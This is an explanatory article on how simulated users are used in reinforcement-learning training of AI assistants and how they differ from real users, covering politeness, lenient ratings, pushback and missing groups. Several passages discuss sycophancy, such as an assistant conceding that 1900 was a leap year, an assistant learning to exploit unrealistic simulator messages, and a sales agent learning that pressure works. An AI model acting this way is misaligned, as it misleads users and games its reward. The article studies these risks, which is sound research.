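# Simulated Users and Real Conversations in Training the Values of AI Assistants

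## What is a simulated user, and why train an assistant on one?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and then goes through further training to answer people usefully. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike training on mathematics problems with known solutions, training on conversations requires a user, because what the assistant should write in its fourth message depends on the reply to its third. A simulated user is a program, now usually another language model, that writes the user's messages.

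Simulated users are older than language models. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) traces simulators learned from data back to 1997 and describes simulated callers whose randomly generated goals were hidden from the dialogue system. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) explains that simulators are attractive because they supply unlimited dialogues, each faster than one with a human.

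### One round of training

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training loop of this kind. The researchers first took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats between people and ChatGPT models, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted, such as rewriting a text concisely. Only the simulator sees this summary, so the assistant has to work out the goal from the messages, as it would with a person who has not spelled everything out.

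The assistant then replies to an opening request, the simulator writes the next user message in response, and the two continue until the simulator produces an end marker or the conversation reaches five exchanges. That limit covers 91% of WildChat conversations.

Two other language models then judge the assistant. Each receives the hidden goal and the whole conversation, and gives a single whole-number score from 0 to 10 based on how well the assistant met the goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The reward is the average of the two scores.

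The last step is the update. Suh and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs the same opening several times, here five. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the five conversations differ. The algorithm compares each conversation's reward r with the average of its group:

advantage of conversation i = r_i − average(r_1, …, r_5)

Suppose the five rewards are 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5. The average is 6, so the first conversation has an advantage of +2, and the update makes the assistant's wording in it more probable. The last two each have an advantage of −1, so the assistant's wording in them becomes less probable. Implementations usually also divide these advantages by the spread of the rewards. No one shows the assistant a model answer. A full run took about 300 update steps with 320 conversations in each, or roughly 100,000 conversations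 in three days.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation T as a product over its exchanges:

P(T) = ∏ P_U(u | c) · P_A(a | c, u)

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next user message, and a is the assistant's reply. P_U describes the simulator and P_A describes the assistant. RL adjusts only P_A, but P_U determines the situations P_A is trained on. If the simulator almost never produces a muddled or angry user, the assistant gets almost no practice with one.

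The reward can come from elsewhere. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. Its reward combines task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, minus a penalty for length. A fixed rule can also supply the reward. τ-bench tests models on agentic tasks in airline and shop customer service, where the model acts through tools over many steps, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Naous and colleagues let the simulator grade the assistant. Before each new message, it writes a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5, and the rating can serve as the reward. Training on these ratings matched training with an outside judge while using less than half the computing. It also means that the same model both reacts to the assistant and grades it.

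It is hard to establish how widely companies train assistants this way. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, complain that published accounts leave out most of the details another team would need. Their own recipe uses a simulated user at one stage, to generate conversations in advance. A language model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail by piling up instructions, revising earlier ones and adding distractions, while various other models play the assistant. RL then trains Rufus-Air only on the final reply in about 13,000 of these conversations, so the simulated user never responds to Rufus-Air during training.

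### Who writes the user's side

The simplest choice is a role-playing simulator, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a user. Suh and colleagues describe this as the most common approach, and it requires no human data. Their prompt, taken from Wu and colleagues, tells the model that it is a human user and should be vague at first to save effort and sometimes make mistakes. They also tested two refinements. One takes the opening message from a real conversation and has the simulator write only the later user messages. The other adds a persona, such as an impatient user who answers clarifying questions with "just guess", or a careless typist who misspells about one word in five. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, arranges simulated users in a similar way, from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones.

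A trained simulator learns from real people's messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to be a perfect assistant makes a poor user because its requests are orderly and cooperative. Fine-tuning on chat logs ordinarily teaches a model to write the assistant's messages. They reversed the roles, so their model, UserLM, learned to predict the user's next message from a summary of the goal and the conversation so far. The last training example from each conversation teaches it to emit an end marker, because real users typically just stop. They kept the goal to a general statement of purpose, because the simulator couldn't be steered towards a task without a goal and repeated the details back when given a fully detailed one. The resulting messages are closer to real ones on most measures. In the comparison by Suh and colleagues, which varied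 only the simulator, the trained kind produced the better assistant.

A trained simulator has learned how people answered particular assistants, in this case GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As RL changes the new assistant, conversations can move beyond what the logs cover. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator's messages may then become unrealistic and that the assistant may learn to exploit them.

UserLM and the simulator trained by Suh and colleagues were both trained on WildChat, so its contents matter. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. The messages came from 204,736 IP addresses. About three quarters of the conversations were with the weaker GPT-3.5, and only 41% went beyond a single exchange. In a sample of English conversations,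 about 62% were requests for creative writing or help with writing, and under 7% were about code. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a study from OpenAI, note that the data is now two to three years old and contains few agentic tasks. In their sample, 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. A later release is several times larger but less clean. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of non-conversational activity in it and leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards.

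Logs can also supply the user's side without a simulator. The new assistant is given a conversation prefix (the opening of a logged conversation, ending with a chosen user message) and writes the next reply, which a judge scores. The user's words are all real, but the exercise ends after one reply.

### Recruited participants and real users

People can also play the user, but the literature uses terms such as "real-world" and "human users" loosely. Wu and colleagues describe a "real-world" study with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Suh and colleagues use the same adjective for 283 people recruited through Prolific, a similar service. Their participants picked a writing task from a prepared list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and compared the replies of two assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic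 Tasks* (2026) uses "human users" for the people who take the simulator's place in τ-bench. The preferences of all these participants are evidence, but they were recruited for a study, whereas a real user has her own purpose and bears the consequences of a bad answer. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) acknowledges that its crowd workers' incentives differ from those of actual users and that its findings may not carry over.

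In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) studied calls to Let's Go, a telephone line that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. They compared 200 calls from the public with calls from 39 recruited participants, who phoned from a laboratory and asked about assigned trips. The participants talked more, and 80.7% of their calls succeeded, against 67% for the public. Real callers interrupted the system and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues suggest that participants were more patient and tried harder, while a real caller might be standing in a noisy street, worried about missing the bus. Some of the difference must come from the quiet room and the assigned trips, and we shouldn't expect the same figures for typed chat in 2026. But real callers were harder to serve, so a study that checks its simulator against recruited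 participants may miss part of the simulation gap, the difference between conversations with simulated users and conversations with real ones.

### Why developers simulate

The first reasons to use a simulated user are cost and speed. Wu and colleagues call it "costly and impractical" to sample many possible continuations of a conversation from people during training. If each of the 100,000 conversations in one of Suh and colleagues' runs took a person ten minutes, the run would need nearly 17,000 hours of human time, and so would every rerun after a change to the method. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also argues for simulation on the grounds that RL needs a great many trial interactions, and without a simulator each one takes up somebody's time. But simulation requires computing power. Only two of the eight processors in Suh and colleagues'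 set-up trained the assistant, while two ran the simulator and four ran the judges.

Training on a simulator also avoids harming real people. RL works by trying different replies, including bad ones, so a half-trained model that experiments on the public will give some people bad advice.

Privacy is another reason to use simulated users, especially for researchers outside the large companies. Sheahan and Carroll explain that developers can examine their own users' conversations but usually cannot share them, which is why so much published work depends on WildChat. A simulated conversation doesn't expose anyone's medical worries or unsent letters, unless the simulator memorized some from the logs it was trained on.

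One technical reason to use a simulated user is that a logged conversation can't adapt to a new assistant's replies. Suppose a logged assistant gave a wrong date and the user corrected it. If the new assistant gives the right date, the logged correction no longer makes sense, and the log doesn't show what the user would have written instead. Only a person or a simulator can respond to the new reply and continue the conversation. This matters a good deal for any behaviour that takes several messages to appear.

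### What counts as an assistant's values

An assistant's aims often conflict. It should be both candid and pleasant, and it should do what the user asks while looking after the user's interests. On a practical definition, an assistant's values are the stable tendencies its behaviour shows when it resolves such conflicts. This definition does not require the model to have beliefs or feelings. One odd reply may be an accident, so a tendency has to appear as a pattern to count as a value.

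A user asks an assistant whether 1900 was a leap year. The assistant correctly answers that it was not, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user says this is wrong because 1900 is divisible by four. The assistant can check its answer, politely stand by it and explain the rule again, or it can apologise and agree that 1900 was a leap year. It has the same facts either way, so its choice depends on how it weighs candour against pleasing the user. An assistant that regularly gives in is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or of the users' own interests.

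An assistant should hold firm only when its answer is right. One that never gave way would pass the leap-year test but frustrate any user who had caught a real mistake, so a fair test also has to include justified objections.

In the training loop, the assistant might stand its ground in two of the five parallel conversations and give in in the other three, and the rewards would determine which behavior becomes more common. The outcome also depends on whether the simulator objects, how hard it presses, and what it does after the assistant stands its ground. The judges' instructions matter too. Suh and colleagues used three criteria, which were fit with the user's goal, usefulness and clarity. The score descriptions mention accuracy, but nothing addresses whether the assistant keeps a correct answer under pressure. Their results, like those of Wu and colleagues, measure the assistant's quality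 by people's preferences and success at tasks, which is not direct evidence about values in this sense.

Pushback, when a user rejects or objects to what the assistant has said, is common enough to matter. Naous and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 238,636 follow-up messages from WildChat and found criticism of the assistant in 14.15% and praise in 1.26%. They also cite an analysis by Baumann and colleagues that puts pushback at 44%, counting interruptions as well as corrections. Neither figure separates users who were right to object from those who were wrong, like the one with the leap year.

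## How do simulated users behave differently from people?

Researchers have compared how simulated users and people behave in customer service, shopping, everyday planning and open-ended chat. The results are direct evidence about the simulation gap, but none of these studies trained an assistant on its simulators, so any effect on an assistant's values has to be inferred from how the users behaved.

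### The same tasks with people and with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares people with simulated users on 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States. Each participant read a description of a customer and a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then chatted with the customer-service agent as that customer and filled in a survey. Three separate groups of participants each covered all the tasks. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so any systematic difference between the conversations comes from the user.

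The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour, which the researchers measured mostly by matching words and patterns in the user's messages. The first, communication style, includes length and politeness. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. The second, information pattern, covers how much the user reveals and how early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. The third, clarification, covers questions, hedging and expressions of certainty. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people. The fourth, error reaction, covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o switched to a different request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

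To turn such rates into a score, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates give 100. GPT-4o's politeness gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its short messages give about 7. The score for a dimension is the average of the results for its measures.

The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores: the four dimensions, the similarity of task outcomes and the similarity of ratings. The outcome score is based on the difference between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people in each of five bands of task difficulty, averaged across the bands and weighted by the number of tasks in each. The ratings score compares a model's answers to the survey with the participants' answers. The human figures show how closely the groups of participants matched one another.

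| Component | People | Best simulator on that component |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| **Whole index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Nearly every row of the table has a different leading model. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the best overall score, 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on task outcomes but scored only 60.3 overall, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether a simulator suits a particular use. More capable models also don't necessarily simulate users better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. UserLM, the simulator trained on WildChat messages, scored 62.0. The researchers think UserLM and the other specialised simulators have trouble following the detailed instructions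 these tasks require.

To make the simulator behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. On the 50-task subset, politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but emotional words became rarer and hedging doubled. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This result comes from one prompt and one model, and a better prompt may exist.

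### One request, played twice

Suppose a customer, Maria Keller, wants to exchange a grey desk lamp for a black one, and the agent opens the wrong order. Both versions below are invented but follow the patterns in the study.

A simulator might begin: "Hi there! I'd like to exchange the grey desk lamp from order W4410982 for the same lamp in black. My name is Maria Keller and my ZIP code is 60614. If black is out of stock, a refund to my card would be perfect. Thank you so much!" The agent opens a different order and offers to exchange a bookshelf. The simulator replies, "Oh, I'm sorry for the confusion! Perhaps we could just do a refund for the lamp instead, if that's easier?" The agent refunds the lamp, and the simulator thanks it warmly.

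A person might begin with "need to swap a lamp". The agent asks for her name and ZIP code, and she types "maria keller 60614". It asks for the order number, and she types "no idea". When the agent offers to exchange the bookshelf, she replies, "No. The lamp." It then asks her to confirm the bookshelf order, and she writes, "I just said the lamp. Are you even reading this?" The agent finally finds the right order and asks which colour she wants. She types "black", then "ok", and closes the window.

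The simulated customer supplied every detail at once, so the agent never had to ask for missing information. She also apologised for the agent's mistake and gave up on the black lamp without complaint. Anyone scoring the transcript would see a delighted customer, although she didn't get what she came for.

The politeness in this example is well supported. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used τ-bench's shop tasks, found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's, although the two groups wrote messages of similar length. The evidence for the anger is weaker. Zhou and colleagues counted emotional words in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, and on the 50-task subset the rate was 1.3% for both people and GPT-5-mini. People also changed their plans more often than GPT-5-mini did, the reverse of the result for GPT-4o.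 In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a standard simulator wrote 54.6 words per message, compared with 9.2 for people, and expressed emotion far more often. Simulators therefore don't lack emotion in general, and some state it explicitly. In one shop task, GPT-4o wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck, where the person had typed just a name and a postcode.

### Higher success and kinder ratings

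The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators, as measured by τ-bench's automatic check of the company's database. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode".

Much of the 14-point difference probably arises because simulated users are easier customers, but some may come from the check itself. The check accepts only one final state of the database, and a person may depart from the script and be content with a solution that the task's designer did not foresee. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They also considered it unsuccessful, or only partly successful, in 33% of those that passed.

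Simulated users also give more generous ratings than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, using the same survey. On whether the agent seemed human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), its average was 1.11 steps higher, which is 55% of the scale. Its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did. GPT-5.1 was lenient about the experience of the conversations, which it had read but not taken part in.

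Generous ratings alone would do little harm in the training loop described earlier, because an extra point on every rating cancels out. They do harm when simulated users add more points for one kind of behaviour than for another, or give nearly every conversation full marks. If all five conversations in a group get the maximum rating, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if a person would have preferred one of the five.

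### A deliberately bad assistant

Simulated users' top ratings would be less worrying if they rated bad assistants lower. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested how users respond to a bad assistant. The researchers paid 897 participants to look for clothes and shoes with a shopping assistant, which produced 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the tasks to an assistant designed to misread keywords, dwell on trivia and search badly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every step. Reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

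The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One was a role-playing simulator whose prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed. Another was given three similar human conversations before writing each message, and the last was fine-tuned on the human conversations. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in a summary on Google's research blog, also titled *ConvApparel*, that the role-playing simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, even though it could quit. The other two showed more frustration and turned down more recommendations, even when the researchers had given them only conversations with the good assistant. This is encouraging because an assistant in training also behaves in ways that are new to its simulator.

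Even with human examples, the simulators were still distinguishable from people. A classifier trained to separate human from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time. A much simpler one, using only single words and word pairs, was right 92% of the time.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the starkest contrast. In the study, 146 people used an AI assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts and how to learn a new skill, producing 2,124 conversations. Simulators built on GPT models held 1,856 conversations on the same kinds of task. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of their conversations, compared with 4.7% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. They also wrote nearly five times as much per message.

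Simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, while people did so in 25.1%. In another 71.7%, people took what they needed and moved on to the next question without giving any feedback. Only about 3% of people's conversations contained any negative feedback.

Human participants were more critical than simulated users in their questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated the practical usefulness of the advice 1.57 on average, while simulated users rated theirs 1.997. Wang and colleagues also had outside annotators grade the simulated conversations, and their average was 1.82. This suggests that the simulated users overrated the advice they received. But the annotators' average was still higher than the participants', so the simulated conversations may also have gone somewhat better, perhaps because people asked for specific things, such as web addresses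 or a weather forecast, on which the assistant was more likely to invent an answer. The two groups did not have identical assistants, since people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But participants gave just as little feedback when the assistant was a GPT model, so this can't explain the difference in praise.

### What people in assigned roles leave out

The people in all these comparisons were recruited participants with no real need behind their requests. Zhou's played a customer from a written description, Wang's received a planning task, and Google's were told to shop as if for themselves.

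This can conceal differences like those Ai and colleagues found in bus-information calls. Besides differing in patience and success, real callers often wanted different information than the participants did. Most real callers opened with a route number, because they knew their bus and only needed the time. The participants tended to open with a place, as their assigned trips required. In that part of the comparison, background noise without speech made up 20% of the real callers' utterances and 2% of the participants'. The calls had a similar overall structure, and Ai and colleagues suggest that a simulator of that structure could learn from either group. But they warn that a system tuned to one group may still be wrong for the other. For example, real callers tend to interrupt, so they need shorter help messages.

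A later test on the same bus line shows that the choice of callers can change which system looks best. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2016) compared three systems, first with speech researchers calling about set trips and then with the public. The system that did best with the researchers completed 89.4% of their calls but only 64.6% of the public's. Another fell only from 74.6% to 71.9%, which was the highest rate of the three with the public. Much of the reversal came from speech recognition, which typed chat doesn't involve. Still, a developer relying on the researchers' calls would have picked the wrong system.

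In both bus studies, the test callers used more words and stayed on the line longer than the public. Simulators tend to differ from recruited participants in the same direction, so they probably differ from real users more than the studies with participants suggest. The quality control in Zhou and colleagues' study may have made its participants even less like real users. A language model screened the human conversations, partly on whether the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, and the researchers kept only those that passed. Someone who gave up in irritation, as a real customer might, could have failed.

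*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones by having seven simulators attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations, taken from WildChat and a similar public collection. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six role-playing simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The role-playing simulators also gave much more positive feedback, and simulated users in general disclosed more about their supposed lives and often expressed joy. UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, including feedback, but it had an advantage because many of the conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Its good result here and its poor one on τ-bench suggest that a trained simulator is realistic mainly in the kind of conversation it has learned from.

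### Anger, distress, persistence and dissatisfaction

Long messages and perfect grammar may affect how an assistant writes, but an angry customer forces it to choose between candour and pleasing him, because a false concession may calm him down. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) provides the best evidence, drawn from real shops, that simulators underplay anger. It reports that simulated customers are more polite and less confrontational than real ones, and have particular trouble with disputes after a purchase. An assistant that trains only with such customers gets little practice in being honest with angry ones.

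There is almost no evidence about distress. The tasks studied, such as returning a lamp or choosing shoes, rarely upset anyone deeply. Liu and colleagues did include 62 conversations about mental health and measured sadness in all their material, but sadness in a message isn't always the user's own. Real users expressed more of it when writing songs and poems than when inventing brand names, a difference that UserLM did not reproduce. It is not yet known how a simulator behaves when it plays someone in real trouble, or whether its messages resemble what such people write.

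In the newest evidence on persistence, simulated users pushed back more often than real users, which contradicts the picture of simulators as agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with an opinion the user had stated. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the next message, and a language model labelled both the simulated message and the real one. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2% after it agreed. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Two Claude models pushed back more after disagreement, much as people did, but their overall rates were far higher, reaching up to half of their messages after a disagreement.

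Luna's objections depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time if a judge considered the assistant correct and 48.8% if not. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time. Luna even disputed opinions it was supposed to hold, once the assistant had agreed with them. Huang did not plan this analysis in advance, and the judge belongs to the same model family as Luna, so "correct" partly means what a related model considers correct. The pattern held with a judge from another company, however. It was also more robust than the finding about disagreement, which disappears if Luna's many "I meant ..." replies count as pushback.

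A real user may wrongly insist that 1900 was a leap year because he believes it. When a simulator like Luna objects, it is more likely that the assistant has made an error, so giving in is right more often than it would be with people. Training with Luna could therefore reward the assistant for giving in readily, which becomes sycophancy when real users are mistaken. No one has yet tested this with Luna.

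Real users can also lose interest, which recruited participants with an assigned goal can't properly show. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for their child. Payment records showed who bought. In a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message at several points. Customers who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their real messages and in 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, a parent wrote "Busy" where the simulator asked about the price. After a sales pitch, real customers seemed to be considering the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. An agent rewarded for arousing interest would learn from this simulator that pressure works.

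Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient removed most of the excess interest overall. But it was still a little too keen when simulating customers who would not buy, and it was now too reluctant when simulating those who would. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. That standard is too strict, because a simulator sees only the conversation so far and has no information about who will eventually pay. Even a perfect one would mix up some future buyers and non-buyers. The finding that the simulator shows excess interest without the instruction is firmer than the conclusion about prompting.

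Honest dissatisfaction is the hardest of these to supply, because people often keep it to themselves. Google's shoppers had reported their own feelings, so Meshi and colleagues could check how well others judged those feelings. They used a correlation that is 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rank everything in the same order. A language model's satisfaction ratings correlated with the shoppers' own at only 0.165, and human readers' ratings did no better, at 0.155. The model and the human readers agreed much more with each other, at 0.579. The model also rated shoppers who used the good assistant as more satisfied and less frustrated than they said they were. A judge that scores training conversations has the same limited view, so it would miss much of this dissatisfaction even if every user were real.

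## How much of the variety of real users can simulators reproduce?

A simulator can match the average user without resembling any real user. If half of users write five words and the other half write a hundred, a simulator that always writes about fifty has nearly the right average. The whole range matters for training because the assistant gets practice only with the kinds of user that appear in training. Like the comparisons in the previous section, research on this range is direct evidence about the simulation gap but not about values.

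### Comparing two populations of users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare whole populations of real and simulated users. It uses 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, half about writing code and half about producing a text, each with a summary of the user's goal. Every simulator received the same goals and pursued them with the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.

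A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated. It covered the user's writing style and how they made requests, responded to the assistant and gave background. The model also classified what each message did, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. The instructions banned words tied to the topic, so that the descriptions would reflect how users behaved rather than what they discussed.

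Next, an embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, which places descriptions with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm divided the pooled descriptions into 500 groups, or clusters. For each cluster c, the researchers calculated the share of real users in it, P(c), and the share of simulated users, Q(c). They compared the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical and can be computed in two directions:

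forward KL = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

backward KL = Σ Q(c) · ln(Q(c) / P(c))

The forward figure is high when a simulator rarely does things that many real users do, and the backward figure is high when the simulator often does things that few real users do.

Suppose there were only three clusters. After a correction like the one about 1900, 60% of real users accept it politely, 30% move on without comment and 10% bluntly insist that the assistant is wrong. For the simulator, the shares are 85%, 14% and 1%.

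forward KL = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.85) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.14) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.21 + 0.23 + 0.23 ≈ 0.25

backward KL = 0.85 ln(0.85/0.60) + 0.14 ln(0.14/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.30 − 0.11 − 0.02 ≈ 0.17

The forward figure is higher, so the simulator's main fault is that it misses behaviours. Blunt users are only a third as common as silent ones but contribute as much to that figure, because the simulator almost never produces them. In Suh and colleagues' training loop, each update of 320 conversations would include about three blunt users instead of 32.

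An empty cluster can make a KL divergence infinite, so Mehri and colleagues smooth the shares first. This lowers their KL figures, so they can't be compared with the one in the example. Their other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, needs no smoothing. It compares each population with the midpoint between the two and averages the results. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical populations to about 0.69 for populations with no clusters in common. For the example, it is about 0.05.

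### How far 24 simulators fall short

Mehri and colleagues tested 22 role-playing simulators and two trained ones, UserLM and HumanLM. HumanLM's developers used RL to train it to match people's underlying states, such as opinions and emotions. For comparison, Mehri and colleagues paired each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table shows selected Jensen–Shannon divergences from real users.

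| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulators are about nine times as far from real users as one set of real users is from another, and on writing about twenty times as far. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.25 is equivalent to 64% of the conversations matching perfectly and the other 36% having no counterpart. The best writing result, 0.411, belongs to UserLM, whose training data overlaps with the test conversations, so it is less impressive than it looks. Without UserLM, the best is 0.466.

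Some of the gap may come from differences between the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, and the simulators talked to a much newer model, which probably gave them less to correct. The comparison between two sets of real users can't account for this, because both sets talked to the older models.

The clusters seem sound. Fifteen annotators looked at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The simulators' ranking also barely changed with a different clustering method or number of clusters. But the size of the gap depends on the written descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary, which is plausible because a real and a simulated user with the same goal will use many of the same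 words.

The researchers also examined which behaviours were in the clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model reproduced iterative problem-solving well, including asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. But it missed users who were terse, businesslike and commanding, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely wrote.

The simulators also resemble one another. Nearly a third of the comparisons between simulators gave a divergence below 0.10, far lower than the divergence between any simulator and people. Replacing one role-playing simulator with another may therefore add little variety to training.

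### Variety from one subject to another

Real users also behave differently depending on what they want. Liu and colleagues built their comparison, called realsim, to capture this. It measures eight dimensions of behaviour in 16 domains, from computer hardware to mental health. The dimensions are what users ask for (intent), how they react to the answers (feedback), what they feel (emotion), what they disclose about themselves (identity), what they already know (knowledge), and the length, linguistic style and errors of their text.

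For dimensions with categories, realsim uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of real and simulated users in each category. In the example with three clusters, it is (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.25, so a quarter of the simulated users would have to change cluster to match the real users. On feedback, UserLM's distance from real users was 6.7%, and the role-playing simulators' was between 25% and 45%.

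Liu and colleagues also checked whether a simulator's behaviour varied between domains in the same way as people's. For the number of words per conversation, the correlation with real users was 0.42 for UserLM and between −0.02 and 0.26 for the role-playing simulators, which hardly adjusted to the subject. Real job applicants mostly asked the assistant to write or revise their documents, while GPT-4o-mini asked for advice on how to write or revise them. UserLM left out the former clients and colleagues whom real applicants mentioned.

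A simulator can use a varied vocabulary and still behave in a narrow range of ways. On a standard measure of lexical variety, real users scored 59 and the role-playing simulators scored between 112 and 153, although the simulators' feedback and disclosures were much less realistic. UserLM scored only 21, perhaps partly because the test limited its messages to 25 words, as UserLM's developers recommend.

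### Who is missing

A simulator can score well overall while leaving out a whole group of people. If it left out a group making up 2% of users and was otherwise perfect, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users would be only about 0.007. Two sets of real users differ by more than that, so finding such an omission requires measuring the group separately.

*Lost in Simulation* recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and were divided into three age bands. Most groups had about 40 people. GPT-4o was the customer-service agent throughout.

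The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, because the comparison is between groups of people, it does not show which features of their messages caused the agent to fail.

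To measure how well a simulator stands in for each group, the researchers divided the tasks into six levels according to the agent's success with simulated users:

calibration error = Σ w_i · |success with people_i − success with simulated users_i|

Here w_i is the share of the human conversations at level i. The error was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 for Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenya, 17.6 for Nigeria, and 18.9 for both India and African American Vernacular English.

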